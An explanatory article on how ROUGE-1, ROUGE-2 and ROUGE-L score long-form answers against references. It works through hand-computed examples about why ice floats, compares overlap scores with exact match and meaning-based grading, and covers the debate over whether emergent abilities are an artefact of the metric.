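# ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and partial credit in the grading of long-form answers

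## Grading long answers against a reference

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are automatic scores for written text. A program compares a text with one or more reference texts that people wrote for the same purpose, counts the single words (ROUGE-1) or pairs of neighbouring words (ROUGE-2) they share, and converts the count to a score between 0 and 1, which many papers multiply by 100. Researchers first used the scores to grade automatic summaries and later to grade answers from question-answering systems, which today are mostly large language models. A ROUGE score takes very little computation, and it gives an answer some credit for every matching fragment, whether or not the answer is right.

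Short answers rarely need a tool like ROUGE. If the question asks for a city, a grader can check the answer against a list of acceptable names. No such list is possible for a long-form answer, which runs from a few sentences to several paragraphs. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), which presents a dataset built from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", gives a typical example. Someone asks why Oreos soften as they go stale when most other foods, such as bread, harden. The answer with the most votes explains that an Oreo is drier than the air and absorbs moisture, while bread is moister than the air and loses it. It then adds a tip about keeping a slice of bread in with the cookies.

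Another person could give the same explanation using words like "water" and "biscuits" and share almost no words with the reference answer. An answer that explained the Oreo but not the bread would be half right. A complete answer could leave out the tip, since the asker didn't request one. In ELI5, 63% of questions have at least one other answer that forum users also voted up.

The *candidate answer* is the answer being graded, and the *reference answer* is the answer it is compared with. Reference answers can be flawed. Fan and colleagues read 500 of theirs and judged that 94.5% fully addressed the question.

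A grader with a reference can use all-or-nothing grading or partial credit. All-or-nothing grading gives the candidate full marks or none. Its strictest form is exact match, which requires the candidate to be the same string as the reference, ignoring differences in capitals, punctuation and articles. Exact match works for "Paris" but not for a paragraph, because two people almost never write the same one. Partial credit gives marks for matching part of the reference. The easiest parts for a program to match are *n-grams*, runs of *n* consecutive words. A single word is a unigram and a pair is a bigram.

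Suppose the reference is "Oreos are drier than air, so they gain moisture and turn soft", which has twelve words, and a candidate reads "Oreos lose moisture to the air and turn soft", which has nine. They share the six words "Oreos", "moisture", "air", "and", "turn" and "soft". *Recall* is the share of the reference's n-grams that the candidate contains, here six of twelve, or 0.50. *Precision* is the share of the candidate's n-grams that the reference contains, here six of nine, or 0.67. *F1* is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, an average that stays close to the lower of the two, and is 0.57 here. This candidate reverses the direction in which moisture moves, yet it scores higher than "The biscuit absorbs water from the surrounding air", which is correct but shares only the word "air" with the reference and gets an F1 of 0.10.

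A made-up pair like this shows only that the failure is possible. Finding out how often it happens with real answers requires an experiment.

### A cheap substitute for 3,000 hours of reading

The method came from machine translation. BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2001, measures how much of a machine translation's wording also occurs in human translations of the same text. It is a precision score, and by the early 2000s it had made the automatic comparison of translation systems routine. Summarisation had no equivalent. Human judges read the summaries at its main public contest, the Document Understanding Conference, which the US standards agency NIST sponsored. In 2004 Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation on that scale would take more than 3,000 hours of work, which is too much to repeat each time a system changes.

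Lin's software package, ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation), counts matching n-grams as BLEU does, but it measures how much of the human summary's wording appears in the system's summary rather than the reverse. This matched the procedure of the conference's judges, who went through a human summary unit by unit, usually by sentence or clause, and estimated how much of each unit's content the system's summary covered. ROUGE replaced their estimates with a count of matching words, and Lin tested it by correlating each system's average ROUGE score with its average coverage score from the judges.

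In that test, every system summarised the same documents, with target lengths from about 10 to about 400 words. Each system's score was averaged over 29 to 624 summaries, so a few odd scores would have had little effect. Lin was building a way to rank summarisation systems, not to grade a single text or check whether its statements were true.

Lin also knew that sentences with different meanings can match the same number of word pairs in a reference. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares only the bigram "the gunman" with it. Partly for this reason, the package includes ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the sentence with the right meaning and 0.50 to the reversed one, so a sentence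 that says the opposite of the reference still gets half credit.

### From summaries to explanations

Question answering did not need ROUGE while its answers were short. Among the datasets that Fan and colleagues list for comparison, the average answer has 2.0 words in TriviaQA and 3.2 in SQuAD. ELI5 has 272,000 questions, with answers averaging about 130 words. To score accuracy automatically, the researchers used F1 for ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L against the top-voted answer. They acknowledged that the score is weakened by the diversity of possible answers to a question, but found it useful for ranking related models when averaged over the whole test set.

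Fan and colleagues compared an extractive system, which copied sentences from web pages, with their best abstractive system, which composed its own. The extractive system scored 23.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, and the abstractive system scored 28.9. But when the researchers checked a sample of answers themselves, with the source documents at hand, they found 40% of the extractive answers accurate and 19% of the abstractive ones. ROUGE-1 had ranked the two systems in the wrong order on accuracy, the quality for which they had brought in ROUGE. The abstractive answers were more often relevant (84% against 68%), and crowdworkers who compared the two side by side preferred them 57% of the time. Fan and colleagues concluded that ROUGE separates models of the same general design reasonably well but cannot rate an abstractive system against an extractive one.

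Later papers repeated that caveat less often than they used the score. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that links eleven datasets to a single copy of Wikipedia, uses the usual measure for each dataset, with exact match for the short answers of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and ROUGE-L for ELI5. All-or-nothing and partial-credit scores therefore appear in neighbouring columns of one results table.

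On Natural Questions, RAG, which looks up passages before it answers, got 44.39% of answers exactly right, while BART, a language model working from memory, got 21.75%. On ELI5, BART did better, scoring 20.55 on ROUGE-L to RAG's 14.05. Perhaps looking things up makes explanations worse, or perhaps the explanations improved and ROUGE-L didn't measure the improvement. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

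As a safeguard, Petroni and colleagues added a second version of each measure, in which an answer earns points only if the system has also ranked the right Wikipedia pages at the top of its search results. Under that rule, the ELI5 score of another system that looks up passages, a version of BART, fell from 17.41 to 1.9. The rule checks the evidence but not the answer's own statements.

The dataset's documentation spread the practice further. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) reproduces the ELI5 dataset card from Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share data and models. The card defines better performance on the task as a higher ROUGE score against the reference, and it includes no warning about comparing different kinds of system.

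In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that topped KILT's public ELI5 leaderboard and argued, partly from that result, that ROUGE-L is easy to game. Other researchers narrowed the task until they could grade it. According to *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), one group studied only how answers use examples, and treated finding a good example as a search problem.

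### Overlap scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ROUGE, although newer methods now compete with it. In the broadest count, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the 3,334 papers on text generation report some automatic metric. Fewer than 1% of papers used a *model judge*, a language model that grades answers, before 2023. In 2025, 46% used one, compared with 43% that used human evaluation. Researchers mostly use these newer methods alongside BLEU and ROUGE instead of replacing them.

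Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and trace part of it to the datasets. Most supply one reference per question, and an overlap score is a fast, repeatable way to grade an answer against a single reference. They also checked 50 papers by hand to see whether they stated what each metric was supposed to measure. Depending on the annotator, only 21% to 36% of the metric mentions came with such a statement. Readers usually have to guess whether a ROUGE score in a results table is meant to measure accuracy, coverage or general quality.

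Three papers from 2026 use the scores in quite different ways. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method by which a model collects written rules from its own earlier attempts. Zheng and colleagues test it on mathematics with exact match, and on open-ended questions in geography, agriculture, medicine and finance with a version of ROUGE-L for texts of several sentences. The average on the open-ended questions rises from 0.1731 to 0.2194, which they take as evidence that the rules carry over useful knowledge. They may be right, but the rise could also come from answers that have moved closer to the references in length or phrasing, and the experiment includes no other measure of the open-ended answers that would tell the two apart.

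Ghoshal and Al-Bustami (2026), in *When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?*, convert ROUGE-1 partial credit into a pass/fail grade. They had two OpenAI models write replies to 60 posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. A program computed ROUGE-1 F1 between each model reply and every recorded human reply, kept the highest score, and marked the model reply "correct" if that score was at least 0.27. On this measure, GPT-4o-mini was 75% accurate when answering in one go without tools.

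The plain language models that Fan and colleagues tested in 2019 give a rough sense of how high that bar is. They averaged 26.4 and 27.8 on ROUGE-1, and crowdworkers found language-model answers almost never accurate. The two datasets differ, so the scores are not exactly comparable. But taking the best match among several human replies makes 0.27 easier to reach, and the 75% is a poor measure of whether anyone would have changed their mind. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami recommend also reporting a measure of meaning.

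*Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how to store changing information in a model's parameters, and reports both ROUGE-L recall and the verdict of a model judge. Its method beats the strongest earlier one on both measures, 57.76 to 44.46 on recall and 53.41 to 34.49 with the judge, so the two agree on which method is better. They agree much less on how good the answers are. On a set of code-reasoning questions, a model without access to the information it needed still scored 37.75 on recall, but only 4.62 with the judge. Many of the answers in these tests are short, which should make them easier to grade than an ELI5 explanation.

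Overlap scores carry some information about whether an answer fits its question. *RECOM* (2026) tested five open models on 11,528 questions from Reddit and compared their scores with a random baseline, in which each answer is scored against the references for a different question. Real answers scored between 16.7 and 21.8 on ROUGE-L F1, and mismatched ones between 11.7 and 12.8. It was harder to tell the five models apart, because their scores were close together and the model that led on ROUGE-L did not lead on ROUGE-2.

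Overlap scores can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) includes a question about the genetic causes of hereditary multiple osteochondromas, a bone disease. GPT-4.1-nano named the genes EXT1 and EXT2, as the reference does. A small open model named a different gene, GNAS, but received a higher overlap score because it shared more of the reference's stock phrasing.

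Counting the words an answer shares with a reference can separate relevant answers from irrelevant ones across thousands of questions and still, on one of them, score an answer that names the wrong gene above one that names the right gene. When does overlap with a reference track correctness?

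## How ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are computed

The answer depends partly on what the program counts, and the counting is simple enough to do by hand. Take the question "Why does ice float on water?" and this reference answer:

> Ice floats because water expands when it freezes, so ice is less dense than liquid water.

The program first converts the text to lower case, drops the punctuation and splits the text into a list of words, so "Ice" and "ice" count as the same word. The reference has 16 words. "Ice" and "water" occur twice each, and the other twelve words occur once each.

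Next it lists the n-grams. For ROUGE-1 these are the 16 single words. For ROUGE-2 they are the 15 pairs of adjacent words: "ice floats", "floats because", "because water" and so on, up to "liquid water". Every word except the last begins a pair, so a text always has one fewer bigram than words. "Freezes so" counts as a pair because the comma has been removed.

The program then does the same with the candidate answer and looks for n-grams that occur in both texts. It caps each match at the number of times the n-gram occurs in the reference. Without the cap, an answer that consisted of the word "water" ten times would get ten matches out of ten and a perfect precision. With the cap it gets two, because the reference has only two to match. *Rep2Text* (2025), which uses ROUGE to measure how much of a text researchers can recover from a language model's internal state, gives the capped count as

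$$m = \sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{candidate}}(g)\big)$$

where *g* runs over the n-grams that the two texts share. The minimum works in both directions. If the reference has "water" twice and the candidate has it once, that is one match.

The last step is a division. Lin defined ROUGE-N, the score for n-grams of any length *n*, as a recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{S \in \text{References}}\ \sum_{g_n \in S} \text{Count}_{\text{match}}(g_n)}{\sum_{S \in \text{References}}\ \sum_{g_n \in S} \text{Count}(g_n)}$$

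The inner sums run over the n-grams of one reference, and the outer sums run over the references. The numerator counts the reference n-grams that the candidate matches, and the denominator counts all the reference n-grams. With a single reference, the formula is *m*/*r*, where *m* is the number of matched n-grams and *r* is the number of n-grams in the reference. Precision is *m*/*c*, where *c* is the number of n-grams in the candidate.

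A general formula combines recall *R* and precision *P*, with a number β that sets how much recall weighs:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,R\,P}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

As β grows, the result approaches plain recall. Lin used this formula for ROUGE-L and set β so high for the Document Understanding Conference that only recall counted. Most later work sets β to 1, which gives F1. Putting in *m*/*r* and *m*/*c* makes it much simpler:

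$$F_1 = \frac{2RP}{R+P} = \frac{2m^2/(rc)}{m(c+r)/(rc)} = \frac{2m}{c+r}$$

ROUGE-1 F1 is the share of all the words in the two texts combined that are matched with a word in the other text. For a given number of matches, an unmatched word lowers F1 by the same amount whether it is in the candidate or the reference, so each added word that matches nothing slightly lowers the candidate's score.

### Three answers about ice

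Suppose three people answer the question.

- The paraphrase: "Freezing makes water take up more space, which lowers its density below that of the liquid."
- The reversed answer: "Ice floats because water shrinks when it freezes, so ice is more dense than liquid water."
- The vague answer: "Ice floats on water because of what happens to water when it freezes."

The paraphrase is correct. The reversed answer gets the physics backwards in two places, and the vague answer is true but explains nothing. The scores below are for lowercased text with no other adjustments.

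| Answer | Words | Matching words | Recall | Precision | ROUGE-1 F1 | Matching pairs | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed | 16 | 14 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 11 | 0.733 |
| Vague | 13 | 8 | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 3 | 0.222 |

The paraphrase shares only "water" and "liquid" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is (2 × 2)/(16 + 16) = 0.125. Its ROUGE-2 score is 0 because it shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference. "Freezing" and "freezes" don't match, and neither do "density" and "dense", because the program compares strings of letters. The word "water" written ten times would have a higher ROUGE-1 F1 than the paraphrase, at 4/26, or 0.154.

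The reversed answer differs from the reference in two words, "shrinks" for "expands" and "more" for "less". It keeps 14 of 16 words, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 28/32, or 0.875. Each wrong word belongs to two bigrams, so the two errors break four of the 15 bigrams ("water expands", "expands when", "is less" and "less dense"). The remaining 11 give a ROUGE-2 F1 of 22/30, or 0.733. A wrong word in the middle of a sentence therefore lowers ROUGE-2 about twice as much as ROUGE-1, but a harmless synonym in the same place would lower ROUGE-2 just as much as the wrong word does.

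The vague answer matches "ice", "floats", "because", "when", "it" and "freezes" once each and "water" twice. Eight matches in texts of 13 and 16 words give a ROUGE-1 score of 16/29, or 0.552. Only the word pairs "ice floats", "when it" and "it freezes" match, so ROUGE-2 is 6/27, or 0.222.

Both scores rank the wrong answer highest and the correct one lowest. The example is extreme, because the correct paraphrase never mentions ice, and most people who know why ice floats would. A correct answer that stays closer to the reference is "Ice floats because water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water." It has 13 matching words and nine matching word pairs, for a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.813 and a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.600. Those scores are good but still lower than the scores for the wrong answer, which says water shrinks.

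### ROUGE-L

Several experiments on long-form answers report ROUGE-L, alone or with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. ROUGE-L replaces the number of matches, *m*, with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Recall, precision and F1 follow from that length as before.

The ice answers score almost the same on ROUGE-L as on ROUGE-1. The reversed answer has the same 14 words in the same order, so it keeps its 0.875, and the paraphrase keeps its 0.125. The vague answer drops from 0.552 to 0.483. Its first "water" comes before "because", while the reference has them in the opposite order, so the longest common sequence ("ice floats because water when it freezes") has seven words where ROUGE-1 counted eight. Lin points out that ROUGE-L can never exceed the F-measure for single words, since it counts a subset of the same matches.

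ROUGE-L has two versions, which can give quite different scores to an answer of several sentences. The sentence-level version treats each text as one long string of words. The summary-level version takes each reference sentence in turn, finds its longest common subsequence with every candidate sentence, and pools the matched words. In Lin's example, a reference sentence of five words, *w1* to *w5*, shares *w1 w2* with one candidate sentence and *w1 w3 w5* with another. Together these cover four of the five words, so recall is 4/5.

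An answer that made the reference's points in a different order would lose marks under the sentence-level version but not under the summary-level one. A common Python package, described below, offers these as rougeL and rougeLsum. It splits sentences at line breaks, so if the answers have none, the summary-level version has no separate sentences to pool.

### Recall, precision or F1

Lin built ROUGE for a conference that set target lengths for its summaries. When all the candidates are about equally long, recall and F1 rank them nearly the same. Long-form answers have no fixed length, so the choice between recall and F1 matters more. The vague answer about ice scores 0.500 on recall, 0.615 on precision and 0.552 on F1.

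Recall, precision and F1 are all legitimate ROUGE-1 scores, and papers in this field use more than one of them. Fan and colleagues graded ELI5 answers with F1, while Shi and colleagues reported recall. Many researchers now get their scores from a short program on Hugging Face that returns only F1, although Lin defined ROUGE-1 as recall.

### Stemming and function words

Stemming cuts the endings off words before the comparison, so that different forms of a word can match. The usual method, the Porter stemmer, reduces both "freezing" and "freezes" to "freez". With stemming on, the paraphrase about ice gets a third match, and its score rises from 0.125 to 0.188. "Density" and "dense" still don't match because their stems differ, and stemming can't match "take up more space" with "expands".

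Removing function words can change scores much more. Taking "because", "when", "it", "so", "is" and "than" out of the reference, and similar words out of the candidates, raises the paraphrase's ROUGE-1 F1 to 0.211, lowers the reversed answer's to 0.800, and raises the vague answer's from 0.552 to 0.625. The vague answer's score rises because most of the words that made it vague ("on", "of", "what", "to") were function words that matched nothing.

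The score depends on the exact list too. If the list also contains "less" and "more", as some do, the reversed answer's score rises to 0.889 because one of its two errors is no longer counted.

Lin tested both settings by measuring the correlation between ROUGE scores and the conference judges' scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. On the 2001 task of summarising several documents in 100 words, with one reference, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.48. Stemming brought it to 0.56, and removing function words brought it to 0.86. On single documents, removal raised the correlation less, from 0.76 to 0.84. On ten-word summaries of several documents, it lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.49. That last figure comes from only six systems, so it may be partly noise, but deleting a third of a ten-word summary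 could plausibly do harm.

Few people who compute ROUGE today remove function words, partly for practical reasons. The original Perl program had an option to remove them. The developers of the Python package that many researchers now use explain on PyPI's *Python ROUGE Implementation* page that they left this option out because the original list had about 600 words borrowed from another package that no longer exists, included numbers and the names of days and months, and had no clear licence. Removing "July" and numbers from an answer to a history question would remove part of its content.

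### Several references

Read literally, Lin's formula pools all the references, so an n-gram that occurs in three references counts three times. This favours candidates that use the words most reference writers chose. Later in the same paper, Lin describes a different procedure, in which the program scores the candidate against each reference separately and keeps the highest score.

The software then applies *leave-one-out averaging*, which Lin calls jackknifing. With *M* references, it leaves out each one in turn, finds the candidate's best score against any of the remaining *M* − 1, and averages the *M* results. This allows a fair comparison with people, because Lin scored human summaries by grading one reference against the other *M* − 1.

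Suppose a candidate scores 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20 against three references. The maximum is 0.60. Leave-one-out averaging gives 0.40 when the best reference is left out and 0.60 when either of the others is, for an average of 0.53. A plain average over the references gives 0.40. Current packages offer different choices. According to Lightning AI's documentation page *ROUGE Score*, TorchMetrics lets the user choose between the average over all references and the reference with the best F1.

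Adding a reference can raise the maximum score but never lower it, so a maximum over ten references and a maximum over two are not directly comparable. The choice of reference also affects the score when there is only one, as is usual.

*References Matter* (2025) measures how much on SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each. It scores every human summary against the other ten. On ROUGE-1, with the maximum over references and a scale of 0 to 100, the best and worst human summaries of the same article lie about 35 points apart on average. Across the summaries that systems wrote, the average range is under 20 points. (The two ranges use slightly different sets of references, so the comparison is rough.)

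These differences affect which system ranks highest. The same study drew one human summary per article at random, ranked 20 systems by their scores against these summaries, and repeated this 100 times. Under ROUGE, the rankings agreed only weakly to moderately, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. When ROUGE took the maximum score over several references, it needed five to ten references per article to produce rankings as stable as BERTScore's with one. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words instead of their spelling. Averaging ROUGE scores over the references gave more stable rankings than taking the maximum.

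On a third dataset, where summaries were at most 75 characters long, rankings were stable even with a single reference. Someone writing an explanation on Reddit has far more freedom than someone writing a 75-character headline, so answers to ELI5 questions probably behave more like the first case, or worse.

### Differences between packages

Programs that use the same ROUGE formulas can give different scores. One Python package is designed to replicate the original Perl program, and its PyPI page warns that some Python versions give different results from the original. Stemming is optional in this package. Hugging Face's program is a wrapper around it, with stemming off by default.

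To average the scores, the wrapper by default resamples them at random many times and reports the midpoint of the resulting averages, so two runs on the same answers may differ in the last decimal places.

Splitting a text into words causes more trouble in other languages than in English. Hugging Face's program does this with a *tokenizer*, and the default one keeps only digits and the letters a to z. A text in another script therefore yields no words and scores zero, even if it copies the reference exactly. Users can supply their own tokenizer, and for many languages they have to. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses ROUGE to grade summaries in several languages with other scripts, including Amharic, Georgian and Burmese.

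### The same summaries, different scores

*A Repository of State of the Art and Competitive Baseline Summaries* (Hong, Conroy and colleagues, 2014) collected the output of twelve summarisation systems for the same 50 sets of news articles. One of the systems, CLASSY 04, was the best official entry in the 2004 conference, and later researchers often used it for comparison. They reported its ROUGE-1 recall as 39.1%, 38.3% or 30.8%, depending on the settings.

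Hong and colleagues then scored all twelve systems with a single fixed set of options. CLASSY 04 got 37.62%, a fourth value for that system. The twelve scores ranged from 35.30% to 39.79%, a spread of about 4.5 points, while the published scores for CLASSY 04 alone span 8.3 points. A researcher who compared a new system with the published 30.8% could therefore have reported a large improvement even if the new system was no better than CLASSY 04.

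They fixed several options, including stemming, keeping function words, and cutting every summary to 100 words. The cut matters because the 2004 conference had limited summaries to 665 bytes, so their word counts could differ, and recall is especially sensitive to word count. For the other options they followed a 2012 study by Owczarzak and colleagues, which found that ROUGE-2 recall with stemming and function words kept agreed best with manual evaluation.

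Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, tested whether that recommendation held up. The title refers to the 8 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 192 versions of ROUGE that result from combining eight kinds of unit to match, stemming or no stemming, keeping or removing function words, scoring by precision, recall or F1, and taking the mean or median over a system's summaries. This count doesn't include the choice of software package or of how to handle multiple references.

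Owczarzak and colleagues had tested six versions of ROUGE. Graham tested all 192 on summaries from the 2004 conference, and their correlation with human scores ranged from 0.293 to 0.786. The best version was ROUGE-2 *precision*, with stemming and with function words removed. The recommended version reached 0.707. When Graham repeated the comparison of summarisation systems with better-performing versions, the conclusions about which systems were ahead changed.

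Graham and the earlier researchers partly disagreed about what a good summary is. The earlier tests compared ROUGE with coverage scores, which are a kind of recall and so may favour recall-based versions, while Graham used an average of coverage and linguistic quality ratings. The best ROUGE setting for one purpose need not be best for another, and neither study looked at answers to questions.

Incomplete descriptions of how ROUGE was computed still make results hard to reproduce. In *AllSummedUp*, Herserant and Guigue (2025) couldn't reproduce published figures for how well ROUGE agrees with human ratings on SummEval, even with the same data and ratings. The earlier paper said that the summaries were compared with the references for each article, but not whether all of the references were used or how the scores were combined.

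The two sets of correlations usually differ by only a few hundredths, but that is enough to change which metric agrees better with human ratings. In the published figures, ROUGE-2 agrees better than ROUGE-1 on coherence (0.184 against 0.167), factual consistency (0.187 against 0.160) and fluency (0.159 against 0.115). In Herserant and Guigue's figures, ROUGE-1 agrees better on coherence (0.18 against 0.15), factual consistency (0.14 against 0.13) and fluency (0.08 against 0.06).

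## Partial credit compared with all-or-nothing grading

ROUGE is one of several rules a program can use to compare an answer with a reference, and switching rules can change a result far more than switching software packages. Exact match accepts only the reference itself. A looser all-or-nothing rule accepts any answer that contains the reference, so "I think it was Paris" passes if the reference is "Paris". The usual partial-credit rule for short answers is word-level F1, which came with the SQuAD dataset in 2016. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an F1 score over two unordered collections of words. This is the same as ROUGE-1 F1, except that the SQuAD program also deletes "a", "an" and "the". A person or a model can also read both texts and judge the answer right or wrong.

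Here is how these rules grade the three answers about ice.

| Rule | Paraphrase (correct) | Reversed (wrong) | Vague (explains nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | fail | fail | fail |
| Contains the whole reference | fail | fail | fail |
| Word-level F1 | 0.129 | 0.875 | 0.552 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.552 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| Verdict on meaning | pass | fail | depends on the question put to the judge |

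Exact match makes one error here by failing the paraphrase. Requiring the whole 16-word reference to appear somewhere in the answer fails it too. A grader could look for a shorter string instead, but the result then depends on which string it uses. "Less dense" fails the paraphrase, which is worded in terms of density. "Liquid" passes both the paraphrase and the reversed answer, and "water" passes all three answers. Even a well-chosen string such as "less dense" would pass an answer that began "Ice is not less dense than water".

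Like ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, word-level F1 ranks the reversed answer first and the paraphrase last, which is the worse error. Only the verdict on meaning grades both answers correctly. A judge who checks whether the vague answer explains what the reference explains would fail it, while a judge who looks only for false statements would pass it.

### The case for partial credit

Exact match suits multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions as well as questions that ask for a name, according to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025). Graders can loosen it by listing synonyms and aliases, though this means more work on the dataset.

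Ghoshal and Al-Bustami loosened all-or-nothing grading for the other half of their study, a set of factual questions about events. They told the models which format to use and required an exact match for counts, dates and yes-or-no answers. Their program also converted number words to digits and accepted an answer that contained the reference. For names of places and events, which people write in several ways, it accepted an answer that contained 60% of the reference by ROUGE-L. Each step prevents a particular kind of unfair failure, and the last one uses a partial-credit score with a pass mark.

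Exact match gives every system a score close to zero on paragraph-length answers, so it can't rank the systems or show whether one has improved, as partial credit can. For example, the answer "Ice floats because water expands when it freezes" gives the cause but leaves out the comparison of densities. All eight of its words match the reference, and its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.667. "The wind pushes it up" shares only the word "it" with the reference and scores 0.095. Exact match gives both answers zero, and yes-or-no grading has to mark the half-right answer either right or wrong.

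The separation works because the wholly wrong answer happens to use different words. The half-right answer still scores below the reversed one. The case for partial credit is strong in principle, but matching words may not fairly represent the parts of an answer that deserve marks.

### Ten steps, each right nine times in ten

The grading rule also affects how progress looks over time. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It gets all ten right with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so its average score is about 35% under all-or-nothing grading and 90% if each correct step earns equal credit.

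| Chance of getting one step right | Average share of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

Judged by the last column alone, the model seems to do nothing for a long time and then learn quickly. The middle column shows steady improvement, but a reader might not notice that at 80% the model still fails nine problems out of ten.

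ROUGE becomes a little more like all-or-nothing grading each time the unit it matches gets longer. If each word of an answer is independently right with probability *p*, and chance matches are ignored, ROUGE-1 recall is about *p*. A word pair matches only if both words are right, so ROUGE-2 recall is about *p*², and exact match on an answer of *L* words succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*L*</sup>. At *p* = 0.9, ROUGE-2 recall would be about 0.81.

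### Are sudden abilities an effect of the metric?

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined *emergent abilities* as those that large models have and small models lack. On many tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing as models grew and then rose steeply. Researchers could not predict the jump from the smaller models' results, which worried people who wanted warning of dangerous abilities.

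Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. They started from the observation that a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as the model grows. If *p* is the probability of getting one token right, then for an answer of *L* tokens

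$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{expected number of wrong tokens} \approx L(1-p)$$

As *p* rises smoothly, the first quantity stays near zero and then rises sharply, while the second falls smoothly. The formula treats the tokens as independent, which they are not, but its curves look much like the published ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they graded each answer as entirely right or wrong, performance jumped suddenly with model size if the answer had four or five digits. Performance improved steadily when they graded the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct answer.

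They also generated more test questions. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on a test of a hundred, so a small test can fail to detect a weak ability. With more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had marked there by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, both of which are all-or-nothing. When the multiple-choice tasks were regraded for the LaMDA model family with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, the jumps in performance disappeared.

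Partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve, however. Summary-level ROUGE-L was among the few BIG-Bench metrics that showed signs of emergence. In a simulation by Schaeffer and colleagues, it fell sharply when the per-token error rate rose only from 0.05 to 0.10.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric but argued that the jumps still matter. A person who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it credit and thought any scheme for doing so would be arbitrary. For example, 37 and 98 are the same edit distance from 38, since each has one wrong digit.

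Wei also pointed out that nobody had used a smooth metric on small models to predict when a larger model would start getting exact answers. Such a prediction would be very valuable. Without it, a smooth score shows only that something was improving before the ability became usable.

The 2022 paper had already tried partial credit on three BIG-Bench tasks in which models write their answers. Performance jumped under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT (a trained model that scores similarity) as well as under exact match. This is direct evidence that all-or-nothing grading doesn't fully explain the jumps. The BLEU and ROUGE results are weaker evidence than they first appear, because Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that both are sharp metrics.

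*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a similar objection to the Brier score, where lower is better. On a test with four options per question, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option gets an average score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, half as much, though neither model knows anything about the questions. ROUGE has the same problem with function words, which can earn a system points even if it knows nothing.

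*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks where the jump remains when the metric changes, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that a metric's mathematical form alone cannot settle the matter, because one must also consider what a score means for mastery of the task. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

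Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) offers the most useful middle position for grading. In its example, an athlete in training jumps a little higher each month, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain within a short time. Both measurements are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the task has a threshold that must be cleared. Many real tasks do, since one wrong step in a chain of reasoning can spoil everything after it.

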